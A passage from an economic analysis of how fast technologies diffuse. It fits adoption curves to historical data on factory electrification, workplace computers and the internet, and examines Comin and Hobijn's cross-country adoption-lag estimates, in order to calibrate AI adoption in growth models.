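Between 1899 and 1929 the log-odds rose by 4.27, or 0.142 a year. A least-squares line through the four points from those years gives almost the same slope, k = 0.141, with a midpoint in late 1918 and a 10–90 time of 31 years.

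Other tabulations of the same censuses give slightly different shares because they define total horsepower differently. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Power Equipment and Energy Consumption* adds up engines and the motors that ran on purchased electricity. That total includes the steam engine behind a factory's own generator but leaves out the motors the generator fed. Devine did the reverse, which avoids counting an engine that drove no machinery itself. Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing*, follow the census definition, and dividing the horsepower of all motors by their total gives 82% for 1929 instead of 78%. Their series also has figures for 1904, 1914, 1925 and 1927. A curve fitted to all eight data points from 1899 to 1929 has k = 0.146 and a 10–90 time of 30 years, so the choice of definition hardly changes the estimated speed of adoption.

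The straight line is only an approximation. The slope of the data fell from 0.29 a year in the 1890s to 0.19 in the 1900s, 0.12 in both the 1910s and the 1920s, and 0.05 in the 1930s. Extended back to 1889, the fitted line puts motors' share of factory power at 1.5%, about five times the actual share.

Part of the slowdown probably comes from assuming too high a ceiling. Half a century later, Devine still put motors at only a little over 85% of the capacity for driving machines. A ceiling of 90% gives k = 0.157 and a 10–90 time of 28 years for 1899–1929. Adding 1939 to the fit also lowers k much less with this ceiling (to 0.148) than with a ceiling of 100% (to 0.120).

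#### From shafts to single motors

In 1909, electric motors supplied a quarter of factory power, but most of them were used the same way steam engines had been. A steam-powered factory had one engine, which turned long iron shafts under the ceiling. Leather belts ran from the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory.

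The earliest electric factories kept the shafts and belts and replaced the engine with a large motor. From the 1890s, some manufacturers switched to group drive, in which a smaller motor turned a short shaft for each group of machines. They could then shut down one department without stopping the others and add a wing to a building without working out how to run a belt into it. In the last arrangement, unit drive, each machine had its own motor, so the shafts were no longer needed.

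Unit drive saved some energy. At the U.S. Government Printing Office, thirteen presses used 12% less electricity per impression with individual motors than when driven as a group. But fuel or purchased power was only about 0.5–3% of the cost of making most goods, and manufacturers soon found that the larger gain was in output. They could arrange machines in the order of the work, install overhead cranes where the belts had been and move a machine without disturbing the others. The printing office credited individual motors with a 15% rise in output. F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor of the time, reported that output gains of 20–30% were common with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

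Unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, became the main form of electric drive only in the 1920s. Toolmakers first had to redesign their machines, and utilities had to make cheap electricity widely available. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to serviceable water- and steam-powered factories that were not yet profitable to replace.

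Measuring electrification in horsepower can distort the fitted curve. A group motor could be sized for the average load of its machines, since they rarely all ran at full power together, while a unit motor had to meet the peak load of its own machine. Devine reports that unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive for the same machines. A factory might have 100 horsepower of direct drive and 100 of group motors, each doing half the work. If it replaces the group motors with 500 horsepower of unit motors, the electric share of horsepower rises from 50% to 83%, although electricity still does half the work.

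The bias in the national figures is probably much smaller than that. Factory horsepower per unit of capital was roughly flat from 1889 to 1919, then rose 36% in the 1920s. If all of that rise came from using larger motors for the same work, the corrected electric share in 1929 is 71%, which lowers k from 0.141 to 0.128 and lengthens the 10–90 time from 31 years to 34.

#### Homes

By 1899, electricity had made about as little progress in homes as in factories. *The Dynamo & the Computer* reports that 3% of American homes had electric lighting that year. If homes had then electrified at the factories' speed, they would have been only three or four years behind. Instead, household electricity became widespread only after 1915, as central grids expanded. Factories did not have to wait for a utility. In 1909 they generated the current for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, and utilities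 became their main supplier only in the following decade. Few families could install a steam engine and a dynamo. The factory curve is therefore a poor guide to adoption by users who cannot build the missing infrastructure themselves.

### Computers at work

The best early record of computer use comes from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households. It carried supplements on computers in seven years between 1984 and 2003, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Computer Use and Ownership*, and added questions about the internet in 1997. The 2003 question was whether people used a computer at their main job, so a clerk at a mainframe terminal and someone who opened a spreadsheet once a week both counted as users.

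*Access and Use Issues* quotes the survey's national figure for 1989 from the census as 36.8% of employed adults. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2003* (2005) reports 53.3% of workers in 2001 and 55.5% in 2003. Kusmin, an economist at the U.S. Department of Agriculture, calculated rates of 28% in metropolitan areas and 18.2% elsewhere for 1984, and 48.7% and 36% for 1993. Weighting these rates so that the corresponding 1989 rates reproduce the national 36.8% gives national estimates of about 26% for 1984 and 46% for 1993.

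With a ceiling of 100%, these five points give k = 0.064, a 10–90 time of 69 years and a midpoint in 1998. With a ceiling of 60%, k more than doubles to 0.142, the 10–90 time falls to 31 years and the midpoint moves back to around the end of 1985.

The 60% curve also fits better, staying within 1.5 percentage points of the data, whereas the 100% curve misses the 1993 figure by more than four. The breakdown by occupation makes a low ceiling plausible too, because further growth had to come mostly from jobs that then involved little computing. In 2003 about 80% of managers and professionals and 67% of sales and office workers used a computer at work, but only 26–28% of workers in services, construction and production did.

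Still, the data don't single out 60% as the ceiling. A ceiling of 58% gives a 10–90 time of 26 years, and one of 70% gives 46 years. The two main curves both put use in 2003 at 55–57% of workers, but they separate quickly after the surveys end, with the lower one reaching 59% by 2013 and the higher one 72%. The 60% ceiling also depends on what computers could do and what they cost in 2003. A cheap handheld device for warehouse workers would raise it. A modeler who takes k = 0.142 from this record should therefore also use the 60% ceiling, or refit the curve.

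#### Two other ways to count computers

ClickZ's *Computer, Internet Use Up Among Americans* quotes census figures for the share of all adults who used a computer anywhere, which was 18% in 1984, 36% in 1993 and about half in 1997. With a ceiling of 100%, k is 0.115 and the 10–90 time is 38 years. Up to 1993, the log-odds rose at about the same rate for adults as for workers. After that, growth slowed at work but sped up among adults as a whole, as people who didn't use a computer in their jobs began using one elsewhere. The census report gave the internet as a big reason.

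Economists can also measure computers as a share of capital. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) uses estimates of the services American businesses got from all their durable equipment. Computers supplied 0.56% of these services in 1979, 4.9% in 1985, 13.8% in 1990 and 18.4% in 1992. With a ceiling of 100%, those shares give k = 0.28 and a 10–90 time of 15 years, which is more than four times as fast as the curve for workers with the same ceiling.

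Two features of this measure explain much of the difference. It adjusts for quality, so the computer share rises when a business replaces an old computer with a faster one, even if nobody new starts using a computer. It also starts at a much earlier stage of adoption. A ceiling of 100% is unrealistic, since trucks and lathes will always supply some of the services, but halving it raises k only from 0.28 to 0.30. While adoption is far below the ceiling, the data determine k well but barely constrain K. The survey of workers has the opposite weakness, because a quarter of them had already adopted computers when it began.

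David used the capital measure to argue that computers were not spreading much faster than electric power once had. On the simplest comparison, computers were faster, rising from about 0.5% to 38% in 18 years (with the last few years extrapolated), while factory motors took 25 years. He thought a fairer comparison was with "secondary" motors, which he treated as a proxy for unit drive. By his figures, their share of factory power grew 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914, almost the same as the 26.4% a year for computers from 1979 to 1997.

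The horsepower figures do not support this. In Atack and Bateman's data, secondary motors' share of total horsepower grew from 3% in 1899 to 22% in 1914, or about 14% a year. Secondary motors are also a doubtful proxy, because Devine defines them as motors running on electricity that the factory generated itself, and each could drive one machine or a whole shaft. On this evidence, computers spread faster as a share of capital than electricity did as a share of horsepower, though the quality adjustment exaggerates the gap.

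### The internet at work

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that 38.3% of workers used the internet or email on the job in September 2001 and 41.7% in October 2003. These two figures are too few and too late in the curve to determine a speed, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, k is 0.068 and the 10–90 time is 65 years. With a ceiling of 60%, as used for computers, k is 0.123 and the 10–90 time is 36 years. With a ceiling of 45%, the 10–90 time is 11 years.

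Lengthening such a short record by assuming that, say, 1% of workers were using the technology in its launch year makes the answer depend on what counts as the launch. The network that became the internet adopted its present protocol, TCP/IP, in 1983, and the World Wide Web became public in 1991. With a ceiling of 60% and the 2003 figure as the other end of the curve, the 10–90 time is 18 years if the curve starts from 1% in 1983 and 11 years if it starts from 1% in 1991.

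In the 2001 survey, 38.3% of workers used the internet. The curve from 1983 gives about 35% for that year, and the curve from 1991 gives about 30%. Adoption had been faster than either curve implies and was already leveling off. The ceiling may have been lower than 60%, or the slowdown may have been temporary, and two surveys are too few to tell which.

### When the clock starts

Choosing a launch date is an even bigger problem for the rule of thumb that a technology reaches a certain share ten years after it appears. Utilities first sold electricity from central stations in 1882. Ten years later, electric motors supplied roughly 0.7% of factory power, judging by the 1889 and 1899 figures. If we start instead in 1892, when Westinghouse began selling a practical alternating-current motor that was simpler and cheaper than earlier kinds, the share after ten years was 8%. The OECD's figure of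 23% for electricity after ten years matches the factory record only if the ten years start around 1898.

The same problem arises with computers. On the 60% curve, 41% of workers were using a computer ten years after the IBM PC of 1981, but only 29% were ten years after the Altair of 1975, the first commercially successful microcomputer. Neither date seems quite right, because the curve reaches 6% of workers, a tenth of its ceiling, in 1970, before any microcomputer existed. That early tail may be an artifact of the formula, but workers were also using mainframes and minicomputers well before the PC, and the survey question doesn't distinguish between these types of computer.

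The table lists the fitted speeds. The start date affects k only in the last two rows, where the curve must pass through 1% in that year.

| Technology and years of data | Unit | Possible start | Ceiling | k | 10–90 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory electricity, 1899–1929 | Horsepower | 1882 or 1892 | 100% | 0.141 | 31 years |
| Factory electricity, 1899–1929 | Horsepower | 1882 or 1892 | 90% | 0.157 | 28 years |
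| Computers at work, 1984–2003 | Workers | 1975 or 1981 | 100% | 0.064 | 69 years |
| Computers at work, 1984–2003 | Workers | 1975 or 1981 | 60% | 0.142 | 31 years |
| Computers anywhere, 1984–1997 | Adults | 1975 or 1981 | 100% | 0.115 | 38 years |
| Computers as capital, 1979–1992 | Equipment services | 1975 or 1981 | 100% | 0.284 | 15 years |
| Internet at work, 2001–2003 | Workers | 1983 or 1991 | 60% | 0.123 | 36 years |
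| Internet at work, 1% at start | Workers | 1983 | 60% | 0.245 | 18 years |
| Internet at work, 1% at start | Workers | 1991 | 60% | 0.408 | 11 years |

The second and fourth rows are the most defensible for a growth model because the lower ceiling fits their data better than 100% does. Their k values are 0.14–0.16, which correspond to an adjustment rate λ of 0.07–0.08 under the previous section's matching rule. The capital row would suit a model that treats AI as a kind of equipment and counts higher quality as more equipment. The internet rows are too fragile to support a parameter by themselves.

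### The wait for productivity

American factories had been installing electric motors for more than thirty years before their productivity began to grow quickly. From the 1890s to the end of the First World War, manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than capital and labor inputs, according to David and Wright. From 1919 to 1929 it grew more than 5% a year faster. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. In Devine's indexes, output per hour worked rose 12% in the 1910s and 72% in the 1920s, while output per unit of capital fell 18% and then rose 52%.

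David attributed the acceleration to the spread of unit drive. *The Dynamo & the Computer* reports his calculation that growth in secondary motors accounted statistically for about half of it, although the census category makes that estimate uncertain. David and Wright later added a cause largely unrelated to electricity. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers had a new reason to save labor just as the technology for doing so became cheap. If half of the acceleration had other causes, its timing is also weaker evidence of how long electrification took to raise productivity.

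Goldman Sachs made a similar estimate for computers in July 2026, described in Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*. The bank's economist Elsie Peng compared industries over time, counting years from the introduction of the PC in 1981. Computing was a slight drag on productivity for the first four years. The gains became statistically significant only after eight years, peaked at about 0.6 percentage points in year twelve, and became visible in figures for the whole economy after about fifteen years.

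As with motors, reorganization was the costly part. Goldman estimates that each dollar spent on hardware needed at least $1.70 of further investment in software, data systems and new ways of working, and that spending on reorganization picked up only in the mid-1990s. The industries that put the most into redesigning work gained the most, ahead of the earliest adopters and the biggest buyers of hardware.

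Lichtenberg applies the same timetable to AI by treating ChatGPT's launch in 2022 as the equivalent of the PC's launch in 1981, which puts the first clear gains around 2030 and the peak around 2034. Goldman's timetable starts at the PC's launch, so it already includes years when PCs were still spreading. Adding it to a diffusion curve would count those years twice.

If each adopter became more productive immediately, the contribution to growth would peak at the midpoint of the adoption curve, so a rough correction is to measure the payoff interval from that midpoint. For computers at work, with a ceiling of 60%, the midpoint was around the end of 1985, about seven years before Goldman's peak in 1993. For factory electricity, the midpoint was between 1916 and 1919, depending on the ceiling, which is five to eight years before 1924, the center of the decade of fast growth. The corrected interval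 is therefore about five to eight years in both cases, much shorter than the decades people usually quote.

This correction depends on the same uncertain ceilings. With a ceiling of 100%, the midpoint for computers moves to 1998 and the gains peak five years before it. The correction also combines a survey of workers with an analysis of industries' investment, and relies on the assumption that Goldman's 0.6 points are an effect on the growth rate. Five to eight years is therefore a plausible range to test, but its margin of error is unknown. The delay belongs only in a model that tracks first use. If the curve already tracks reorganized work, as a series for unit drive would, the gains should come with adoption and the extra delay should be close to zero.

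Recent American data do not settle whether AI is ahead of this timetable. Syverson (2026) puts productivity growth at about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s. However, the acceleration began while investment in AI was still small relative to the economy, and it coincided with a rise in business formation and job changes during the pandemic. Syverson concludes that this timing is evidence against AI being the only initial cause. A modeler who calibrated the payoff interval to this acceleration would get a delay of roughly zero, but probably by crediting AI with growth that was at least partly due to other causes.

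### Tracking a technology through job ads

Measuring adoption shares requires surveys that ask about a technology early enough, and the computer surveys began when a quarter of workers had already adopted computers. Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2025), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, avoid this problem by using existing text. They search patents, job postings and companies' earnings calls for phrases associated with new technologies, then track where the related jobs appear. They trace 56% of the technologies with the greatest economic impact to two places in the United States, Silicon Valley and the Northeast Corridor.

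Hiring then spreads very slowly to the rest of the country. An earlier version of the paper, by Bloom, Hassan and colleagues, estimated that this takes around 50 years. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2021), citing the 2021 version, reports that average pay in jobs using a new technology also falls 15% within the technology's first decade, as hiring moves from a few highly skilled occupations to less skilled ones.

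The 50 years cannot be used as a 10–90 time, because they measure how evenly a technology's jobs are spread across the country. Most firms could be using a technology while the jobs that name it remain concentrated in a few cities. Job ads also tend to name a skill while it is scarce. Once nearly every office worker can use a spreadsheet, employers may stop mentioning it, and the count can fall while use is still rising. The method is better for detecting early adoption, when a survey would find almost no users, and for showing which regions and occupations adopt later. In a growth model with several regions, a modeller could use it to set the order and spacing of the regions' midpoints, and take k from adoption shares.

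## What the cross-country lag estimates measure

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates that countries have adopted major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. This figure is easy to misuse in a model of AI because it combines countries as different as Nigeria and the United States, and technologies as different as steamships and the internet. It also covers only the time before a technology arrives in a country. The same method gives an American average of about 21 years, and only eight years for personal computers.

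Two working papers have the same title as the published article. The later one, Comin and Hobijn (2008), covers the same 15 technologies and 166 countries as the article, but its mean lag is 47 years. The more detailed figures below, such as the lags for individual technologies, come from that version. The earlier one, Comin and Hobijn (2006), covers 19 technologies in only 21 countries, and neither average comes from it.

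### Counting telegrams instead of adopters

Few countries surveyed who was using a new technology, but many recorded how much of it they had. *The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) introduced the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology dataset, which collects such records for over 100 technologies in more than 150 countries since 1800. Most of its series are quantities, such as telegrams sent, cars in use, kilowatt-hours generated and tons of steel made in a particular kind of furnace.

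Such a quantity mixes the extensive and intensive margins. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, give the example of credit card transactions per person, which equal the share of people with a card (the extensive margin) times the number of transactions per cardholder (the intensive margin). A country with few transactions may have received credit cards late, or it may have had them for decades and used them little. Comin and Hobijn needed a way to tell these cases apart without knowing how many people had a card.

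### A technology as a growing set of versions

Their solution starts by modeling a technology as a growing set of versions, called vintages. The first tractor was one vintage, and each improved tractor was another. New vintages appear continuously at the world frontier, each slightly more productive than the last, and a country adopts each one D years after it appears. If the first vintage dates from 1900 and D is 30, the country starts using the technology in 1930. By 1950 it has every vintage from 1900 to 1920.

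The delay exists because introducing each vintage has a fixed cost, which is higher for vintages close to the frontier. Barriers to adoption raise this cost and so lengthen D. Market size does not affect D, because Comin and Hobijn assume that a larger market raises the cost of introducing a vintage as much as it raises the profit from it.

Newer vintages raise productivity at a steady rate because they are better. Having more vintages to choose from also raises productivity, but this gain fades over time. With the paper's parameter values, the greater range makes productivity rise roughly in proportion to (t − T)^0.3, where t is the current year and T is the year the country adopted the technology. Each doubling of the range therefore raises productivity by about 23%, but doublings take longer as the range grows. Going from one year's worth of vintages to two takes a year, and going from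 twenty years' worth to forty takes twenty. As productivity rises, the technology's output gets cheaper and people buy more of it, so use climbs steeply after the technology arrives and more slowly later.

### Reading the date from the bend

Comin and Hobijn turn this into an equation that they can fit to the CHAT records:

ln(use) = A + ln(GDP) + B·t + C·[0.3·ln(t − T) − 0.7·ln(GDP per head)]

The constant A sets the level of use and differs by country. The GDP term accounts for richer and larger economies buying more of everything, and the GDP-per-head term accounts for higher wages making production more expensive. B·t is a steady trend that comes from better vintages and cheaper equipment. The adoption lag D is T minus the year of invention.

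T appears only inside a logarithm, so it affects how quickly growth slows down. The term ln(t − T) rises by 1/(t − T) a year, which is 0.10 ten years after adoption and 0.02 fifty years after. Once income is accounted for, growth in a country's use that is still slowing sharply implies that the technology arrived recently, while a nearly constant growth rate implies that it arrived long ago. The level of use does not affect the date, since doubling a country's use in every year would raise A by 0.69 and leave T unchanged.

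The estimation has two steps:

1. Fit the equation to American data. This gives A and T for the United States, along with values of B and C that should hold in every country.
2. Keep those values of B and C, and fit A and T separately for each other country.

Comin and Hobijn chose the United States as the baseline because they considered its data the most reliable and its markets the least distorted. They fit the other countries one at a time, so bad data in one doesn't affect the estimates for the others. Anything odd in American history, however, can affect them all. For example, American use of passenger railways and telegraphs declined late in the period, and the resulting trend fits badly in countries that had no such decline.

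The procedure recovered the true lags to within about two weeks on average when run on data simulated from the model. The main uncertainty is whether real countries follow the model. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, tested the assumption that C is the same everywhere by letting it vary. In 94% of cases they could not reject the common value, though a test on noisy data can easily fail to reject a wrong value. The lags estimated with a common C and with a varying C had a correlation above 0.9 overall, but much of that reflects the large differences between technologies. Within a typical technology the correlation was 0.78, so a country's place in the order of adoption is less certain than the overall correlation suggests.

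### Steamships in four countries

Comin and Hobijn date the invention of the steamship to 1788, when an American inventor patented a steamboat design. Their data are the tonnage of steam and motor ships in use. The last two columns show how fast ln(t − T) was growing in two later years, using each country's estimated date as T.

| Country | Estimated adoption | Lag | Growth in 1920 | Growth in 1990 |
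|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1813 | 25 years | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Argentina | 1868 | 80 years | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Japan | 1901 | 113 years | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| Nigeria | 1959 | 171 years | Not yet adopted | 3.2% |

Japan used more steamship tonnage than Argentina, but its estimated adoption date is 33 years later because its curve was steeper. Japan's higher tonnage is reflected in A. By 1990 the American and Argentine curves were bending at almost the same rate, although their adoption dates are 55 years apart, so records that start late contain very little information about T.

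The equation fits three of these countries well, explaining 85–96% of the variation in tonnage. For Japan it explains 14%, because the Second World War destroyed almost the entire merchant fleet and the model cannot represent that loss. The Japanese date still passed the paper's tests for a usable estimate, because they check the date and its standard error, not how well the equation fits.

An estimated T is the arrival date that best explains the later shape of the curve, and it can be far from the year anyone first used the technology. Comin and Hobijn date electricity from 1882, when the first commercial power station opened in New York, but their estimated American lag is 20 years. They date railways from 1825, when the first regular service for goods and passengers began in England, but their British lag for passenger railways is 106 years, which would mean that Britain adopted the passenger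 train in 1931. Comin and Mestieri later left Britain out of the first step for railways because its data lack the early phase of diffusion.

### Which estimates survived

Fifteen technologies and 166 countries make 2,490 possible pairs, of which 1,278 had more than ten annual observations. Comin and Hobijn kept 836 of these. They discarded 45 as imprecise and 397 as implausible because the estimated adoption date was more than ten years before the invention.

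They identify three causes of implausible dates. In some countries the data were too noisy to show the bend, so the procedure fitted the flat part of the curve and put adoption far in the past. In others, including some African countries that went through decolonization or civil war, growth in use sped up when the model required it to slow. Some records also began long after the technology arrived.

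The standard for precision was loose, allowing a standard error of T as large as the square root of the number of years between the invention and 2003. For electricity that is 11 years, so a usable estimate could have a margin of error of more than twenty years in either direction. Such errors matter less for an average over 93 countries than for any one country.

The losses were also uneven across technologies. All 60 internet estimates remained, but only 67 of 142 for the telephone and 29 of 94 for air freight. Comin and Hobijn note that estimates for older technologies in poor countries were especially likely to be missing, which probably makes those countries' average lags look too short.

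### What the average contains

In the 2008 version, the mean lag is 47 years, the median is 35 and the standard deviation is 39. A few very long lags pull the mean up. The average lag is 118 years for steamships and 101 for passenger railways, compared with 14 for personal computers and 8 for the internet.

The mean therefore depends heavily on the list of technologies. With equal weights, it is 46 years for all 15 technologies, 30 without the four invented before 1850, and 12 for only the five invented since 1950. None of these averages is the correct one, because the 15 are not a random sample from any natural population of technologies. Comin and Mestieri got a mean of 42 years from 25 technologies, and Fink and colleagues got 41 from 31. These similar means are weaker evidence than they would be from independent studies, because the later studies build on the earlier ones and reuse many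 of the same technologies.

Differences between technologies account for 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries account for 18%. Another 11% cannot be assigned to either, because the surviving technologies differ from country to country. The remaining 17% is unexplained. For a modeler, then, the choice of comparison technology matters about three times as much as the choice of country.

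#### The quarter of income differences

Comin and Hobijn also calculated how much poorer a country should be if late adoption were its only disadvantage. In their model, a country D years behind has the productivity the leader had D years ago. With productivity growing 1.4% a year and capital adjusting to match, each year of lag lowers income per head by about 2%. A country 35 years behind the United States would have half the US income per head.

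Across 123 countries, the income gaps predicted in this way had a correlation of 0.51 with the actual gaps, and the slope of the relationship was about 0.25. That slope is the basis for the claim that adoption lags account for at least a quarter of income differences. Among rich industrialized countries, the slope was close to 1.

The calculation is an accounting exercise and doesn't show that a country would become richer by the predicted amount if its lags shortened. Countries with good schools or stable governments may adopt technologies early and also be rich for reasons unrelated to early adoption. The missing estimates for poor countries probably shrink the measured differences in lags, which would make the one-quarter figure an underestimate.

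### Arriving everywhere, used unequally

Lags leave much of the income gap unexplained because a country can adopt a technology and then make little use of it. Comin and Mestieri therefore remove the effects of income and of the lag from the constant A and interpret what is left as the intensity with which a country uses the technology. A longer lag shifts a country's curve to the right, and a lower intensity shifts it down.

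In these estimates, "intensity" is broader than the intensive margin, because it rises both when each firm uses more of a technology and when more firms use it. Taxes, scarce credit or missing complements, such as roads for cars, can lower it.

They fitted the extended model to 25 technologies in 139 countries and compared 17 rich countries with the rest. They call the rich group Western, although it includes Japan. The table shows what their fitted trends imply for technologies invented in three different years. Intensity in the rich countries is 100% by definition.

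| Year of invention | Lag, Western | Lag, rest of world | Intensity, rest of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1882 | 23 years | 41 years | 40% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

The gap in lags almost closed while the gap in intensity widened. In the working-paper version, Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013) illustrate the change with two pairs of countries. Indonesia's steamship curve was 131 years behind Britain's, while Vietnam's personal computer curve was 11 years behind the United States'. The vertical gap between the curves, which reflects the difference in intensity, was 0.9 log units for steamships and 1.6 for computers.

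Average income in the Western group was 1.9 times that of the rest in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put the estimated trends into their growth model, it reproduced about three-quarters of this widening. Lags accounted for most of the effect in the nineteenth century, and intensity accounted for most of it in the twentieth. In their 2010 paper, which used 15 technologies, they attributed 44% of income differences between countries to intensity.

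A modeler should not multiply a country's use of AI by these percentages, because intensity in the model works like productivity and affects quantities much more than proportionally. With Comin and Mestieri's average settings, raising intensity by 1% raises the output made with the technology by about 4.6%. An intensity of 50% would therefore mean far less than half as much use relative to income.

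The widening gap also compares older technologies with newer ones, so it doesn't imply that countries drift apart in their use of any one technology. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found that within a typical technology countries converged by 4% a year, which would halve a gap in about 17 years. *Technology and Development*, a later update of the data by the Center for Global Development, reports strong convergence in the use of consumer technologies and slower, partial convergence in production technologies. Production technologies are more relevant to a growth model, so widespread use of chatbots at home would be weak evidence that a country's firms had caught up.

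### Why these curves are not logistic

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito also found that logistic curves fit poorly once the data include how much each adopter uses. Comin and Mestieri describe a later version of their test, which set out to fit a separate logistic curve to each of 5,678 combinations of technology and country. It left out 1,291 cases where the data covered only the late stages, making a fit impossible, and another 466 where a better technology was replacing the one measured. The logistic failed in 53% of the remaining 3,921 cases. In some, the fitted speed was negative, as for cars per head in Tanzania, where the population grew faster than the number of cars. In others, the curve implied that use began before the invention or absurdly late.

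The most common failure, with 1,098 cases, was a ceiling that kept rising. Rail freight, air freight and the number of personal computers have no fixed maximum, because a growing economy can always use more. But a share of workers or firms cannot exceed 100%, and Comin and Hobijn's own model is roughly consistent with an S-curve for such shares.

A modeler can therefore keep the logistic curve for the share of firms or workers that use AI. It would be a poor choice for total queries, computing time or spending on AI, which resemble tons of freight. A model that needs those quantities should multiply a logistic share of users by a separate path for use per user that keeps growing.

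### Three ways to misuse 45 years

The simplest error is to use 45 years as a fixed delay in a model of the American economy, which would put the first American use of generative AI in 2067.

Treating 45 years as a 10–90 time is a harder mistake to notice, because the results are less absurd. It implies a speed of k = 0.098, about a third slower than the 0.14 fitted to American factory electricity and office computers. The cross-country estimates don't support this number, because T measures when a country starts adopting a technology, not how long adoption takes after that.

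A modeler could also mistake 45 years for the average wait in a partial-adjustment model, which would make λ = 1/45, or 0.022. If the automatable share is growing at g = 0.5, AI then does 4% of the tasks it could do. That is about a third of the 12% it does with λ = 0.07, the value from the American records of electricity and computers.

### Extracting a lag for a leading country

Comin and Hobijn report the average lag for each technology and, separately, how far each country or group of countries was from that average. Adding the two gives a lag for the United States.

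| Technology | Invention | World mean lag | US difference | US lag | Implied US adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamships | 1788 | 118 | −93 | 25 | 1813 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 101 | −44 | 57 | 1882 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 | −52 | 2 | 1878 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | −37 | 20 | 1902 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 | −31 | 15 | 1900 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | −6 | 8 | 1981 |
| Cellphones | 1973 | 15 | −5 | 10 | 1983 |
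| Internet | 1983 | 8 | −3 | 5 | 1988 |

Across all 15 technologies, the American lag averages 21 years, with a median of 20. Individual rows can be badly wrong. The railway date, for example, is 13 years after the first transcontinental line opened. Comin and Mestieri's trend for the Western group is a useful check because it averages out such errors. It gives a lag of 23 years for a technology invented in 1882 and 11 years for one invented in 1973, close to the American figures for electricity and personal computers.

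The next step is to match the model's starting date to the one behind the estimate. Comin and Hobijn count personal computers from the first machine built around a microprocessor, in 1973. The American lag is six years if counted from the Altair of 1975 and zero if counted from the IBM PC of 1981. The estimated American adoption date for the internet is three years before the World Wide Web became public. A modeler who counts from the first product that ordinary people could use should expect a lag near zero in the leading country. Generative AI fits this pattern, since about a quarter of American workers were using it at work two years after ChatGPT came out. A model of the United States needs an adoption speed and a ceiling for chatbots but no arrival lag, though it may need a lag for kinds of AI that nobody sells yet.

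If the model does need an arrival lag, the modeler has to connect the date T to a diffusion curve. In 1902, the estimated American adoption date for electricity, electric motors supplied about 8% of factory power. That is close to the 10% threshold Griliches used for hybrid corn, which suggests treating T as the date when adoption reaches 10% of its ceiling. The midpoint then comes half a 10–90 time later, at T + 2.2/k. With k = 0.141, the midpoint for factory motors falls in 1917, about a year before the midpoint fitted to the horsepower data. The match may be partly luck, because Comin and Hobijn's electricity series counts all the power generated in the country, not only what factories used.

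In the model, D is also the age of the best vintage in use. An American lag of eight years for personal computers would therefore mean that the newest computer in any American office in 1990 dated from 1982, which is clearly false. Assuming a constant distance from the frontier makes the equation easier to estimate, but a modeler should not infer from it that American firms will always use AI models several years old.

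### When the world distribution is the right input

A model of the world economy should use the full range of lags, because AI reaches different countries at different times. The useful number in such a model is how far each region lags behind the leader, since subtracting the leader's lag from the region's cancels out the choice of invention date. The table gives these gaps, calculated from Comin and Hobijn's differences from the mean.

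| Years behind the United States | Electricity | Personal computers | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | −6 | 2 | 1 |
| Japan | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Other OECD countries | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan | 47 | 6 | 2 |
| Latin America | 33 | 8 | 4 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 49 | 6 | 4 |

Each lag shifts a region's diffusion curve to the right without changing its speed. The order in which regions adopt may be easier to predict than the length of time between them. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that the ranking of countries by level of use is very similar from one technology to the next.

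The two right-hand columns leave out many of the slowest countries. A country-technology pair needed more than ten annual observations by 2003 to enter the sample, so a country whose records started after about 1993 could not appear. That caps the measurable lag at around 20 years for technologies dated from 1973 and around ten for the internet. The longest estimates are close to these limits, with a 99th percentile of 20 years for cellphones, 19 for personal computers and 11 for the internet. Only three sub-Saharan countries have an internet estimate, compared with 24 for electricity, and those three were probably among the region's earliest adopters. A global model that uses the table should include a group of later countries with longer lags than the table shows.

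The averages also count every country equally. A modeler should weight countries by GDP when studying world output, or by population when studying how many people have access to AI. Weighting by GDP gives the leading countries far more influence and shortens the average lag.

When countries start adopting at different times, the world's adoption curve is also flatter than any single country's. Suppose countries with half of world GDP take ten years to go from 10% to 90% adoption of AI, and the rest follow the same curve ten years later. World adoption then takes about 16 years to go from 10% to 90%. A modeler who fitted one curve to the world total would conclude that firms everywhere adopt slowly, even though the extra years come entirely from the second group's later start.

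Comin and Mestieri also describe a cruder measure, the usage lag, which is the number of years since the United States last had a country's current level of use per person. Uruguay generated as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States had in 1949, a usage lag of 41 years. Spain's usage lag for personal computers in 2002 was 13 years. Usage lags can be calculated without a model, but they combine late arrival with low intensity. A country that permanently uses half as much of a technology per person as the United States has a usage lag of 23 years if American use is growing 3% a year and of about two years if it is growing 30% a year. With a technology growing as fast as AI, a country could have a short usage lag even if its use per person stayed far below that of the United States.

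## Whether the shortening of lags carries over to AI

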